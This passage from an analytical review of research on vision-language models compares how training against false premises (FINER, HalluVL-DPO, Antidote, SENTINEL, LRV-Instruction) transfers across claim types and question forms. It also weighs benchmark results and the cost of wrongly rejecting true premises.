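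By this standard, four of the twelve results where the training and test kinds differ can't be distinguished from zero: attribute training tested on "what" questions, relation training tested on attributes and on "what" questions, and "what" training tested on objects. Of the other eight, six are gains of 3.2 to 7.0 points and two are losses.

The margins also leave out variation between training runs. A second run on the same data, with the examples in a different order, could give somewhat different scores. Xiao and colleagues report no repeat runs in the paper or its supplement, so the size of this variation is unknown.

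Their main results list slightly different scores for the same model, such as 23.5% instead of 25.5% on "what" questions before training. But the scores after training on all four kinds differ by nearly the same amounts, so the gains hardly change. This looks more like a small revision of the questions than noise from training.

### How general is the rejection pattern?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that FINER "fosters a more general rejection pattern that transfers beyond the seen subset". On the project's web page, they write more cautiously that the models "transfer somewhat". The matrix fits the cautious wording better, because training on the kind of question being tested adds 11.8 points on average, while training on another kind adds 1.9.

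The object-trained model is the best evidence for a general habit. It gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points on all four kinds of false claim, roughly as expected if it had learned a single skill that applies to all of them. But object training delivered only about a quarter of the attainable gain on relations and 15% of the gain on "what" questions. Weak visual perception can't explain the shortfall, because the same model reached 66.7% on relations after direct training.

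It is much more certain that transfer to relations is weak than that transfer to attributes is strong. The attribute ratio of 0.94, which would mean nearly complete transfer, is sensitive to small errors because direct training on attributes adds only 4.8 points. A two-point error in the object-trained model's attribute score could put the ratio as low as 0.52 or as high as 1.35, while the same error on relations would keep the ratio between 0.14 and 0.38.

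Relation training is the clearest case of narrow learning. The model gained 16.9 points on relations, changed little on attributes and "what" questions, and lost 5.0 points on objects. The small change on attributes is striking because the relation data also contains false attributes, which should have helped the model there. Phi-4-14B was instructed to count possessions and properties as relations, and one published training example changes a wristwatch's black leather band to a white one.

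It is unclear why the object score fell, because paired accuracy drops when a model accepts more false questions or rejects more true ones, and the subset results don't separate the two. The relation-trained model scored 91.4% on RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, against 91.5% before training, so the drop doesn't seem to extend to simple existence questions. Attribute training left the RePOPE score at 91.5%, while object training raised it to 93.5% and "what" training to 92.9%.

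Changing the question form mattered at least as much as changing the claim type. Attribute training added only 1.0 point on "what" questions, compared with 21.0 from training on "what" questions directly, even though their false premises are also about attributes. A model can evidently get better at rejecting a gray door when a user asks whether it can see one, but barely improve when the user assumes the gray door is there. Training on "what" questions transferred better to attribute questions, adding 3.4 of a possible 4.8 points.

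However, the answer format changes along with the question form. For a false "what" question, the correct option is a full correction, and the other options are names of objects. For the direct questions, the correct option is one of four that start with "No". The low ratio of 0.05 may therefore be partly due to unfamiliar options.

The gains that do carry over may also come from the models getting better at checking a list item by item, since all the direct questions can contain long descriptions. After training on all four kinds, InternVL3.5-8B gained 2.6 points on questions with one attribute and 13.1 on questions with three. Practice with lists of objects could easily help with lists of attributes, but that skill would differ from a habit of checking what a short, ordinary question assumes.

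Question length can't explain all of the gain, since the same model gained 13.0 points on questions with a single relation and 16.0 on those with three. Recalculating the matrix with only the shortest questions would be a better test. FINER-CompreCap has enough of them, with 560 pairs that name one object, 966 with one attribute and 1,217 with one relation.

Training on all four kinds, with about a quarter of the relation examples, gained 14.3 points on relations, compared with 16.9 from relation training alone. On attributes, it did slightly better than attribute training alone. The different kinds of question may have reinforced each other, or 40,000 examples of one kind may be enough for most of the gain. Training on 40,000 relation examples alone would show which. On "what" questions, mixed training gave only half the gain of training on them directly.

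### Supervised fine-tuning on the same data

Xiao and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT, which imitates only the preferred answers. They trained models with each method on false questions alone and on a mix of false and true questions. The last two columns give accuracy on RePOPE and MMStar, a test of general visual ability.

| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" | RePOPE | MMStar |
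|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| SFT, false only | 47.4 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 38.7 | 69.1 | 61.7 |
| SFT, false and true | 37.5 | 49.5 | 55.2 | 18.9 | 92.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO, false only | 75.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 93.1 | 68.3 |
| DPO, false and true | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

SFT on false questions alone probably taught the model to deny too much. Its accuracy on RePOPE fell from 91.5% to 69.1%, and adding true questions raised it to 92.2%. DPO on false questions alone caused no such drop, although all its preferred answers rejected something. Adding true questions still raised DPO's score on relations from 52.4% to 64.1%.

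SFT with both kinds of question roughly halved the object score, from 74.2% to 37.5%, and the reason is less clear. One likely reason is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Xiao and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for SFT (0.0001) than for DPO (0.000005). The drop of almost five points on MMStar suggests that SFT did some general harm unrelated to false premises.

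The answer format may also have contributed to SFT's poor results. SFT trained the model to write sentences that start with "Yes" or "No", while FINER requires a single letter and allows at most three tokens. The model did well on RePOPE, which asks for "yes" or "no". But it can't have lost the ability to answer with a letter altogether, because its relation score rose. The experiment shows that this particular SFT recipe works badly, but a different one might still teach premise correction.

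### Large and small gains on other benchmarks

To test on outside benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues trained four models on every kind of FINER question. DASH tests whether a model can tell if a single object is present, using images chosen because they tend to mislead models. CRPE tests whether a model understands single relations. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-14B |
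|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 58.0 → 57.4 | 74.6 → 76.6 | 68.3 → 74.5 | 55.8 → 61.3 |
| POPE | 88.2 → 88.8 | 86.4 → 87.2 | 88.6 → 89.4 | 89.5 → 90.2 |
| AMBER | 78.1 → 85.0 | 85.2 → 85.8 | 88.2 → 88.6 | 88.0 → 89.4 |
| CRPE relations | 56.5 → 56.0 | 69.9 → 70.7 | 67.7 → 68.0 | 67.2 → 69.0 |
| HaloQuest | 44.2 → 63.5 | 74.8 → 80.8 | 62.4 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 71.0 |

The largest gains are on HaloQuest. Because models answer its questions in their own words, these gains are good evidence that the training affects more than multiple-choice answers. InternVL3.5-8B's score rose from 64.4% to 80.7% on false premises and from 51.2% to 66.9% on questions that the image doesn't contain enough information to answer. On visually difficult questions, it fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The other three models show the same pattern.

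The second gain is surprising because FINER's training data is built from true and false descriptions and has no category of unanswerable questions. The models seem to have become more likely to say that something is wrong with a question, but no better at interpreting hard images. The steady scores on visually difficult questions also suggest that the models aren't rejecting every question. HaloQuest has no true versions of its false-premise questions, so its results can't rule out some over-rejection.

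The CRPE results also suggest that InternVL3.5-8B learned mainly to reject false relations in questions like FINER's. The model gained 14.3 points on FINER's relation questions and 0.3 on CRPE. If training had made it much better at seeing how objects relate to each other, it should have gained more on CRPE.

The AMBER results are also uneven across categories. LLaVA-1.6 rose from 58.7% to 78.8% on the relation questions, which only ask whether two objects touch. Every other category score, for every model, changed by less than two points. LLaVA-1.6 may have had an unusual weakness on these questions that almost any training on false relations would have fixed.

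POPE's label errors hide part of InternVL3.5-8B's gain from training. On the easiest questions, where the absent objects are chosen at random, the model's score fell from 93.3% to 92.7% with POPE's labels but rose from 95.4% to 95.9% with RePOPE's corrected ones. The gain was largest, from 88.5% to 90.9%, where the absent objects often appear with the ones in the image.

Training had little effect on general ability. The average over six other benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. The only individual score that fell was Qwen2.5-VL's on questions about charts, by 0.6 points. The models would have scored lower if they had started to refuse ordinary questions.

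All these results come from models trained on the full mixture, so they can't show which kind of false claim was responsible for a gain. Among earlier methods, several models trained to reduce hallucination score poorly on FINER, and LRV-Instruct-V2 gets only 4.0% to 6.8% of pairs right on FINER-CompreCap, close to guessing. But those models started from weaker base models, and without their scores before training there is no way to tell how much transferred.

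### Counts, image text and other models

FINER has no separate questions about false counts or misquoted text, so the matrix has no row or column for either, but the training data isn't free of them. Phi-4-14B's instructions allowed it to change numbers and printed text when it edited attributes, and one example of a relation edit turns "contains two plastic bags" into "contains three paper bags". For a model trained on these edits, a good score on a separate test of counts wouldn't show transfer to an entirely new claim type. Object edits keep the number, as when "two cats" becomes "two bicycles", so the object-trained model would be the right one to test on counts.

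Success with attributes may be a poor guide to how well training on objects works for counts. *Before the Token Commits* (2026) compares claim types mainly in diffusion models, which build an answer by refining many words at once. Accuracy reached 90% on whether objects exist but dropped severely on counts and relations. MMaDA-Base accepted 64% of false counts and 62% of false relations. Lumina-DiMOO accepted almost no false counts, but only because it rejected 95.4% of the true ones. If counts resemble relations in training as well as in testing, training on objects should deliver only a modest part of the possible gain on counts.

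There is even less evidence about false claims involving text in images. Scores on TextVQA, which asks models to read such text, changed by at most 0.2 points. The models can therefore still read, but TextVQA doesn't test whether they would object when a user misquotes a sign.

The shared wording is another limit. One of the five training templates, "Can you see ... in this image?", is identical to the benchmark's template, and the answers match too. Because the wording is equally familiar for every claim type, the comparison between types is cleaner. But the matrix can't show how much of any gain would remain in a conversation where people phrase things differently.

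Finally, the matrix covers a single model, and others may differ. After training on all four kinds, LLaVA-1.6 gained 23.1 points on objects and 16.6 on relations, while InternVL3.5-8B gained 2.1 and 14.3. LLaVA-1.6 started at 25.3% on objects, so it had far more to learn from object questions, and its transfer ratios could be quite different. Stronger models may also need this training less. InternVL3.5-38B answered 50.9% of the "what" pairs correctly without it, compared with 30.1% for the trained 14B version.

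## HalluVL-DPO and Antidote: absent objects in direct questions and in presuppositions

In FINER, training on direct questions about attributes barely helped when a question took the false attribute for granted, but the answer options also changed with the question form. HalluScope, a benchmark that Khayatan and colleagues released in April 2026, allows a closer comparison because it includes both forms of question about the same absent object. Like PVFH-Bench, it covers only false claims about whether objects are present, so it can test transfer between question forms but not between claim types.

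### Four questions about each image

HalluScope has three direct questions per image, one about an object that is present, one about a random absent object and one about a plausible absent object. A fourth question presupposes that the plausible absent object is in the image. For a picture of a woman walking on a beach at sunset, the direct questions might name the woman, a toaster and seagulls, and the fourth might be "What are the seagulls doing in the image?"

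To find plausible absent objects, Khayatan and colleagues measured how often objects appear together across the dataset. A candidate $c$ gets a score that sums over the objects $s$ in the scene:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{s} \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(c,s)}{P(c)\,P(s)}\right)$$

Here $P(c,s)$ is the share of images that contain both objects. Suppose seagulls appear in 1% of images, surfboards in 2%, and both in 0.2%. The two then appear together ten times as often as they would by chance, so a surfboard in the picture adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score for seagulls. Only images with at least three verified objects qualify, so the candidate has to suit the whole scene rather than one object.

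An object detector then checks that the candidate is absent. In doubtful cases, Qwen2-VL-7B checks the suspicious region for the object. In one image, the detector reported a handbag with nearly 60% confidence, but the object was a shopping bag. The benchmark also tests Qwen2-VL-7B, so using it as a filter may have removed some objects that it would have got wrong.

The direct questions require a "yes" or "no". For the presupposition questions, GPT5-mini judges whether the model's answer treats the object as present. It must classify ambiguous answers as not treating the object as present, so an evasive reply counts as a success. As in PVFH-Bench, all the presupposition questions are about absent objects.

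### Corrections from the model's own answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Antidote*, trained models on both question forms, using synthetic images. A language model rewrites a caption and lists objects that would normally accompany the scene but aren't in it. An image generator draws the scene with instructions to leave those objects out, and a detector checks the result. For example, one image shows a speedboat on open water near a city, with no bridge, and the question about it is "What is the bridge made of in the background?"

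Wu and colleagues ask the model they want to train this question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that there is no bridge. The answer given with the hint becomes the preferred one, and the other becomes the rejected one. The hint does not appear in the training prompt, so the model has to learn to give the corrected answer from the image alone. Wu and colleagues discarded about 15% of the samples because the two answers were too similar to be of much use.

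Training only on false presuppositions made the model too cautious, so the final set of 20,000 samples has 5,000 questions with false presuppositions, 5,000 with true ones, 2,000 direct existence questions and 8,000 requests for a description. The true presuppositions may do little to counter this caution, because LLaVA-1.5 already accepts nearly every premise. When a presupposition is true, both of the model's answers will usually accept it, so the two answers will differ only in details.

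HalluVL-DPO, the training method of Khayatan and colleagues, follows a similar procedure but also uses false hints. When a question is about an object that is present, a hint that the object is missing can produce a rejected answer that denies the object is there. Training on this preference pair directly teaches the model not to object to such questions.

Another kind of training example, called an attribute pair, also starts from a question with a true premise. In one pair, the question is what colours the lights on some skyscrapers are. The preferred answer is blue and white, and GPT5-mini writes the rejected answer, red and yellow. Both answers accept that there are lights, so the model can't learn to prefer the right one by denying objects more often. The false attribute is in the rejected answer, not in the question.

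For descriptions, the problem was length. When only one side of a pair had hints, Qwen2-VL-7B's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its rejected ones 185. Training on these pairs alone shortened the model's descriptions by more than 70%, since a short description mentions fewer things that could be wrong. Khayatan and colleagues added pairs whose two responses were similar in length. Some had hints on both sides, and in others the model had to continue a description after a false sentence.

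The final mix also has 20,000 samples. In round numbers, 3,300 have false presuppositions, 3,300 have true ones, 3,300 are attribute pairs, 4,000 are direct existence questions and 6,000 are descriptions.

A weighted version of HalluVL-DPO gives more influence to answer pairs with a clear contrast. A language model scores each pair from 1 to 3, and the score multiplies the DPO loss for that pair. Two near-identical answers get a 1. For example, a pair gets a 2 if both answers accept nonexistent cars but one has slightly more relevant detail, and a 3 if one answer describes nonexistent high heels and the other points out that there are none.

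Khayatan and colleagues divide each pair's weight by the average weight for its kind of question. If four pairs of one kind have weights of 3, 3, 3 and 1, the weights become 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4. Without this step, questions with false presuppositions would influence training more than the other kinds, because they tend to produce the clearest contrasts.

A smaller experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 9,000 pairs per run, shows the effect of those contrasts. Training on pairs with a score of 3 instead of 2 raised recognition of plausible absent objects from 74.82% to 88.95%, but lowered recognition of present objects from 88.40% to 74.65%. The gain and loss almost cancel out, so on direct questions the clearer pairs seem mainly to have made the model say "no" more readily, without making it better at telling present objects from absent ones. Rejection of false presuppositions also rose, from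 64% to 81.05%.

### A double dissociation

SENTINEL, a third training method, uses image descriptions rather than either kind of question. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write several candidates for the next sentence of a description. Two detectors then searched the image for the objects each candidate mentioned. A candidate became a rejected answer if both detectors failed to find one of its objects, and could become a preferred answer if they found them all. Objects on which the detectors disagreed were ignored. The method then added a correct sentence to the description and repeated the process, so that the model learned to avoid the first invented object, which often leads to others.

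The table gives Khayatan and colleagues' measurements of the three methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both columns show the percentage of correct responses about plausible absent objects. "Tuned" means that they searched for better training settings than the original ones.

| Training | Direct question | Presupposition question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.50 | 5.85 |
| SENTINEL | 65.42 | 4.79 |
| Antidote, original settings | 60.05 | 39.91 |
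| Antidote, tuned | 53.90 | 81.78 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 76.50 | 83.54 |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 81.28 | 84.65 |

After tuned Antidote training, the model rejected 81.78% of the false presuppositions, up from 5.85%, but it became slightly worse at saying the same objects were absent when asked about them directly. SENTINEL, by contrast, raised accuracy on the direct questions by 6.9 points, but the model still accepted about 95% of the presuppositions.

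This pattern, which psychologists call a double dissociation, suggests that recognizing an absent object and objecting to a question about it are at least partly separate skills, and that training can improve either one alone. SENTINEL's results alone would be weaker evidence, because presupposition questions might be a harder test of the same ability, with a little training improving scores on the easier direct questions first. But in that case, a method that raised presupposition rejection by 76 points should have raised direct recognition too.

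Differences in answer format are unlikely to explain this. SENTINEL trains a model to write sentences, which the presupposition questions require, while the direct questions require only a single word. If format were the reason, SENTINEL should have helped more with the presupposition questions than with the direct questions.

The SENTINEL half of the pattern is less certain, because the 6.9-point gain is modest and a model that starts at 5.85% has to change a lot before its score moves, so the score could miss some improvement. The Antidote half is striking because the training data included 2,000 direct existence questions, yet the score on plausible absent objects didn't rise.

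After a single kind of training, Qwen2-VL-7B shows a similar separation between recognizing that an object is absent and correcting a question that presupposes it. Weighted HalluVL-DPO raised the model's rejection of false presuppositions from 57.96% to 82.83%, while its accuracy on direct questions about the same objects barely changed, from 85.33% to 84.82%. Like the models in PVFH-Bench, it could already tell that most of these objects were absent, and training made it say so more often.

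HalluVL-DPO improved both scores for LLaVA, but its data contains thousands of examples of each question form. LLaVA could therefore have learned to handle each form separately, without any transfer between them or a general habit of checking.

### More presuppositions, worse direct answers

An experiment in the supplement to *Antidote* more cleanly isolates transfer from false presuppositions to direct questions. Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on increasing numbers of questions with false presuppositions, then tested it on synthetic images from CP-Bench, their benchmark of true and false presuppositions, and on POPE's direct questions.

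| Training questions | False presuppositions rejected (%) | POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 85.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 85.1 |
| 3,000 | 48.4 | 84.7 |
| 5,000 | 67.0 | 84.4 |
| 6,000 | 75.0 | 83.5 |
| Full mixture of 20,000 | 71.0 | 88.1 |

Each increase in the training data improved the handling of presuppositions and slightly lowered the POPE score. According to the supplement, the score fell because the model began to deny objects that were present. Learning to reject "What is the bridge made of?" when the image has no bridge therefore did not improve the model's answers to "Is there a bridge?" The full mixture reversed the decline, and Wu and colleagues credit the direct existence questions in it. We would expect this if each question form needs its own training data.

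The amount by which training can change the model matters as well. Wu and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Wu and colleagues ran Antidote on LLaVA-1.5-7B at four ranks with these results:

| LoRA rank | CP-Bench (F1) | POPE (F1) | Errors in descriptions (%) | MMBench, general ability |
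|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.4 | 86.07 | 36.7 | 64.3 |
| 32 | 12.7 | 86.68 | 28.5 | 64.1 |
| 64 | 82.9 | 87.89 | 18.1 | 65.4 |
| 128 | 87.8 | 85.67 | 23.9 | 47.3 |
| 256 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

The F1 score combines the share of false presuppositions a model catches with the share of its objections that are justified. At rank 32, the model described images more accurately and did slightly better on POPE, but its handling of presuppositions hardly changed. At rank 128, it did best on presuppositions but scored below the untrained model on POPE. These two results resemble those of SENTINEL and tuned Antidote, respectively, although both ranks used the same training data.

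This complicates the double dissociation. It still suggests that the two skills can change independently, but the difference between SENTINEL and Antidote could be partly due to how strongly each method changes the model, not only to the examples each one used.

It also makes the exact figures hard to reproduce. With the original settings, the re-implementation by Khayatan and colleagues rejected only 27.70% of the false presuppositions in CP-Bench, whereas Wu and colleagues reported 73.1% on their test set. The tuned version reached 78.51%. Different judges and differently built training data may explain some of the gap, but the method's results also go from almost nothing to excellent between ranks 32 and 64.

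Other training methods that Wu and colleagues tested fit the same pattern, with one partial exception. HA-DPO, an earlier method for reducing hallucination, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 on POPE from 86.07 to 86.87, but the model's rejection rate for false presuppositions fell from 3.0% to 2.4%. The partial exception was SeVa, another preference method, which raised F1 to 86.66 and presupposition rejection to 14.3%. Training can therefore somewhat improve performance on both forms at once, though 14.3% is still far below the 73.1% that Antidote achieved with presuppositions in its training data.

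### Removing one kind of training pair

Khayatan and colleagues also tested which parts of their training mixture produced which gains. They removed each kind of pair in turn, except descriptions, and added more of the remaining kinds to keep the total at 20,000. Most removals mainly hurt performance on tests with questions structured like those in the removed pairs, but removing the attribute pairs hurt performance on all the benchmarks.

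The results appear only as a rescaled radar chart, with no table of the underlying scores. Readers can compare patterns in the chart, but they cannot tell whether removing the attribute pairs lowered the score on a given test by two points or twenty, or calculate a transfer ratio.

The results for the other pairs are further evidence against strong transfer between question forms. If training on presuppositions were a good substitute for training on direct questions, removing the direct questions should have done little harm. But a removal experiment only shows whether a kind of pair adds something that the rest of the mixture lacks, so a skill that several kinds teach equally well would look unimportant each time one of them was removed. Training on each kind alone, as Xiao and colleagues did in FINER, would measure transfer directly.

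The attribute pairs are the most interesting exception to narrow learning here. They use the same questions as the pairs with true presuppositions and differ only in how the answers are produced, yet removing them hurt performance more. A plausible explanation is that the other pairs often let a model improve by denying things more often, as when the choice is between "there is no bridge" and "the bridge is made of steel". To prefer blue and white lights over red and yellow ones, the model has to use the colors in the image.

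That would support the idea of a general checking habit, since practice in reading details from the image would help with several kinds of test. But GPT5-mini wrote the rejected answers in the attribute pairs, while the model itself produced the answers for the true presuppositions. The benefit may therefore come partly from more varied wrong answers, which is why Khayatan and colleagues added the pairs. And because the questions have true premises, the result doesn't show that training on false attributes helps with absent objects. Training on the attribute pairs alone and then asking about the missing bridge would test this.

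### The cost in true presuppositions

Unlike HalluScope, CP-Bench can show whether a model that rejects more false presuppositions also rejects more true ones, because half of its questions have true presuppositions. Its test set has 1,000 questions about real photographs, and a separate set has 1,000 about synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues sort the questions into items, scenes, activities and knowledge, but these are topics, not types of claim. For example, "What is the tag on the milk?" and "Is the toilet lid open or closed?" both presuppose an object that isn't there.

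Khayatan and colleagues used CP-Bench to test their models as well as the re-implemented Antidote:

| Model and training | False presuppositions rejected (%) | True presuppositions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 19.19 | 87.97 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HalluVL-DPO | 63.38 | 75.27 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, weighted HalluVL-DPO | 75.00 | 69.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 0.54 | 100 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, tuned Antidote | 78.51 | 70.54 |
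| LLaVA-1.5-7B, HalluVL-DPO | 71.22 | 75.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, weighted HalluVL-DPO | 73.51 | 72.43 |

Weighted HalluVL-DPO nearly quadrupled the share of false presuppositions that Qwen2-VL-7B rejected. But the trained model also rejected about three in ten true presuppositions, up from about one in eight before training.

Qwen2-VL-7B became much better at distinguishing true premises from false ones, rather than just objecting more often. It gained 55.8 points on questions with false premises and lost 18.4 on questions with true ones, whereas a model that objected at random would lose as many points as it gained. When Qwen2-VL-7B accepts a premise in this evenly balanced test, the premise is now true 74% of the time, up from 52%.

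Khayatan and colleagues defend the trade-off by pointing to positive recognition, the accuracy on direct questions about objects that are present. For Qwen2-VL-7B, this barely changed with weighted training, falling from 93.32% to 92.03%, and its scores on general tests also held up. The defence is weaker for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose positive recognition fell from 94.85% to 84.30%.

Even for Qwen2-VL-7B, positive recognition measures only whether the model can still confirm that a fork is present when a user asks directly. It doesn't measure whether the model wrongly objects or declines to answer when a user asks what the fork is made of. HalluScope shows that success with one question form doesn't guarantee success with the other, whether the premise is true or false. The relevant figure is the fall from 87.97% to 69.59%.

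Whether that fall is acceptable depends on how often people's presuppositions are false. Let $f$ be the share that are. The trained Qwen2-VL-7B handles more questions correctly only if

$$55.81\,f > 18.38\,(1-f)$$

which requires $f$ to be above about 25%. In 1,000 questions of which 100 have a false presupposition, the untrained model would handle about 811 correctly and the trained one about 701. Ordinary users presumably ask about things they can see most of the time, so by this count the training would often do more harm than good. It could still be worthwhile where an invented answer is much worse than an unnecessary objection, for example if a blind user asks what the label on a medicine bottle says.

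The scoring may overstate the harm somewhat, because the judge counts a reply such as "I can't tell" as a rejection even when the object is present and the model is only unsure of the detail. A model might reasonably decline to guess what kind of wine is in a cup, for example. The same rule also inflates the models' scores on false presuppositions, because "I can't tell what brand the tablet is" counts as a success even though it never says that there is no tablet.

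F1 also summarizes this trade-off poorly. Khayatan and colleagues calculate it with true presuppositions as the target, so a model that accepts everything scores about 67, slightly more than the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B's 65.46. Weighted training raises the score only to 71.52. Wu and colleagues treat false presuppositions as the target instead. The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, which hardly ever objects in either evaluation, has an F1 of 5.7 in their results and 66.79 in Khayatan and colleagues' table.

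The size of this trade-off can vary, however. The F1 and rejection rate that Wu and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B after Antidote imply that it rejected 73.1% of false presuppositions while still accepting about 87% of true ones. For the 13B version, the figures are 78.3% and about 91%. These results come from a different judge and the original training run, which the re-implementation did not reproduce, but they suggest that a model can learn to object this often without rejecting three in ten valid questions.

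## LRV-Instruction: older training data on tests it was not made for

HalluVL-DPO and Antidote trained models mostly on questions about absent objects. The older LRV-Instruction dataset, from 2023, covers more kinds of false claim. If training on varied false claims teaches models a general habit of checking, models trained on this dataset should do better even on tests it was not designed for. Results exist for two such tests, and both look bad at first.

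### Three kinds of false instruction

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced LRV-Instruction, a dataset of about 400,000 instructions across 16 kinds of task. LRV stands for "Large-scale Robust Visual". They built it because most models of the time had learned only from instructions that fitted the image, which they suspected was why the models answered "yes" to almost anything.

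GPT-4 wrote the instructions without seeing any images. For each photograph, it received captions of about 21 regions, with their coordinates, and had to answer its own instructions in fewer than 30 words. It also wrote three kinds of misleading instructions. The first introduces something that isn't there, such as a hot-air balloon. The second gives a real object a false attribute, such as clothes that a woman in the picture isn't wearing. For the third, GPT-4 altered names, events, dates or numbers in the captions of news photographs and charts.

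These kinds don't match the claim types in a transfer matrix. The prompt for the first kind asked for nonexistent objects, activities, attributes and interactions, so a researcher who selects that kind can't train on absent objects alone. Counts and spatial relations have no categories of their own. The data is also noisy. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable.

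Liu and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples as a test and edited unclear ones by hand. One original instruction was to observe a rainbow-coloured sign reading "Le Louvre", and the edited version asks whether the model can see the sign. The edit turns the presupposition that the sign exists into a direct question, which is usually easier for models.

### Gains from a new data mix

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, and tested them on MME, a general test with yes-or-no questions. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on questions whose right answer was "no" and from 62% to 69% on those whose right answer was "yes". MiniGPT-4 also improved on both, so neither model's gains came only from answering "no" more often.

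The false instructions may not explain all of the improvement, though. For mPLUG-Owl, the new data replaced an older set of instructions, so the comparison is between two datasets that also differ in their tasks and answer lengths.

On POPE, the gain depended on how the absent objects were chosen. Accuracy rose from 52% to 86% for random objects, from 57% to 73% for common ones, and only from 60% to 65% for objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Before training, mPLUG-Owl's scores on random objects were close to those of a model that always answers "yes". Training evidently improved its ability to deny out-of-place objects much more than plausible ones.

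GPT-4 also graded answers to the three kinds of false instruction from 0 to 10. Training raised mPLUG-Owl's score from 4.20 to 8.90 on nonexistent things, from 2.46 to 6.50 on false attributes, and from 2.57 to 6.25 on altered knowledge. All three kinds were in the training data, so these gains show the effect of direct training rather than transfer.

A smaller experiment varied the mix of true and false instructions. A model trained only on true instructions got fewer than 10% of the false ones right, and one trained only on false instructions got 10% of the true ones right. With equal numbers of each, accuracy was 92% on true instructions and above 80% on false ones. With twice as many false instructions as true ones, accuracy on the true ones fell to 87%.

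### Close to guessing on FINER

Xiao and colleagues tested a later model, LRV-Instruct-V2, on FINER, which hides one false detail in a longer description. The table compares its paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap with that of three other models. LLaVA-RLHF and RLAIF-V were trained with other methods for reducing hallucination, and the LLaVA-1.6 result is from before any FINER training.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" |
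|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| LRV-Instruct-V2, 13B | 6.1 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 11.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 25.3 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| RLAIF-V, 12B | 62.2 | 39.6 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

LRV-Instruct-V2 did no better on FINER-DOCCI, scoring 5.2% to 6.3%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination on earlier datasets doesn't directly carry over to FINER, and that the base model matters a great deal. The second conclusion weakens the first, because an old base model could account for the whole difference. LLaVA-1.6, a newer model with about half as many parameters and no special training against false premises, beats LRV-Instruct-V2 on all four kinds of question.

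The multiple-choice format may also have hurt LRV-Instruct-V2's results. LRV-Instruction trains models to answer in short sentences, so the model may have handled the letter options badly even if it recognizes false claims well in conversation.

A score this low is also hard to interpret. LLaVA-RLHF probably scored below chance on relations because it accepted most premises. LRV-Instruct-V2 may have guessed, accepted most premises, or done some of each. Separate accuracies on the true and false questions would help distinguish these cases.

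### True questions about blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues avoided the problem of the old base model by training a recent one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 12,000 LRV examples, half of them with false premises. They then tested it on questions that made sense for their original images but had been paired with other images that didn't contain the answers. This is quite different from testing it on false claims about a valid image.

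Each question appears separately with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The ten domains include chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents and video frames. When the untrained model was shown a black image and asked where the colon is most prominent, it answered that it was in the upper right.

Ahmed and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. A language model judges each response using a caption of the image that the tested model saw. A response doesn't count as a mirage if it points out the problem or describes what the wrong image shows. The judge flagged 96% of the responses that human annotators considered mirages, but the annotators agreed with only 60% of its flags, so the true rates are probably lower than the reported ones.

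The table gives the percentage of mirages after different kinds of training on the same model. The last column gives the percentage of valid questions the model declined to answer.

| Training examples | Blank image | Same domain | Another domain | All three | Valid questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 1.6 |
| Valid images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
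| LRV-Instruction | 82.2 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 | 1.4 |
| Generic refusal | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| All four image conditions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 22.2 |

Training on LRV-Instruction raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 73.9%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that learning to reject false questions about valid images doesn't teach a model to decline valid questions about invalid images. The LRV model clearly didn't learn to decline reliably, but given the row above it in the table, it is much less clear that training on false premises did any harm.

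### The valid-only control

A model trained only on correct answers to questions without false premises also had a higher mirage rate after training, at 96.4%, so some of the rise after LRV training may come from fine-tuning in general. The LRV model's mirage rate was 22.5 points lower than this model's.

The sign of the transfer ratio depends on the baseline. Compared with the untrained model, training on LRV raised the mirage rate by 29.2 points, while direct training, which used all four image conditions, lowered it by 38.6, for a ratio of −0.76. Compared with the valid-only model, LRV lowered the rate by 22.5 points and direct training lowered it by 90.3, for a ratio of 0.25.

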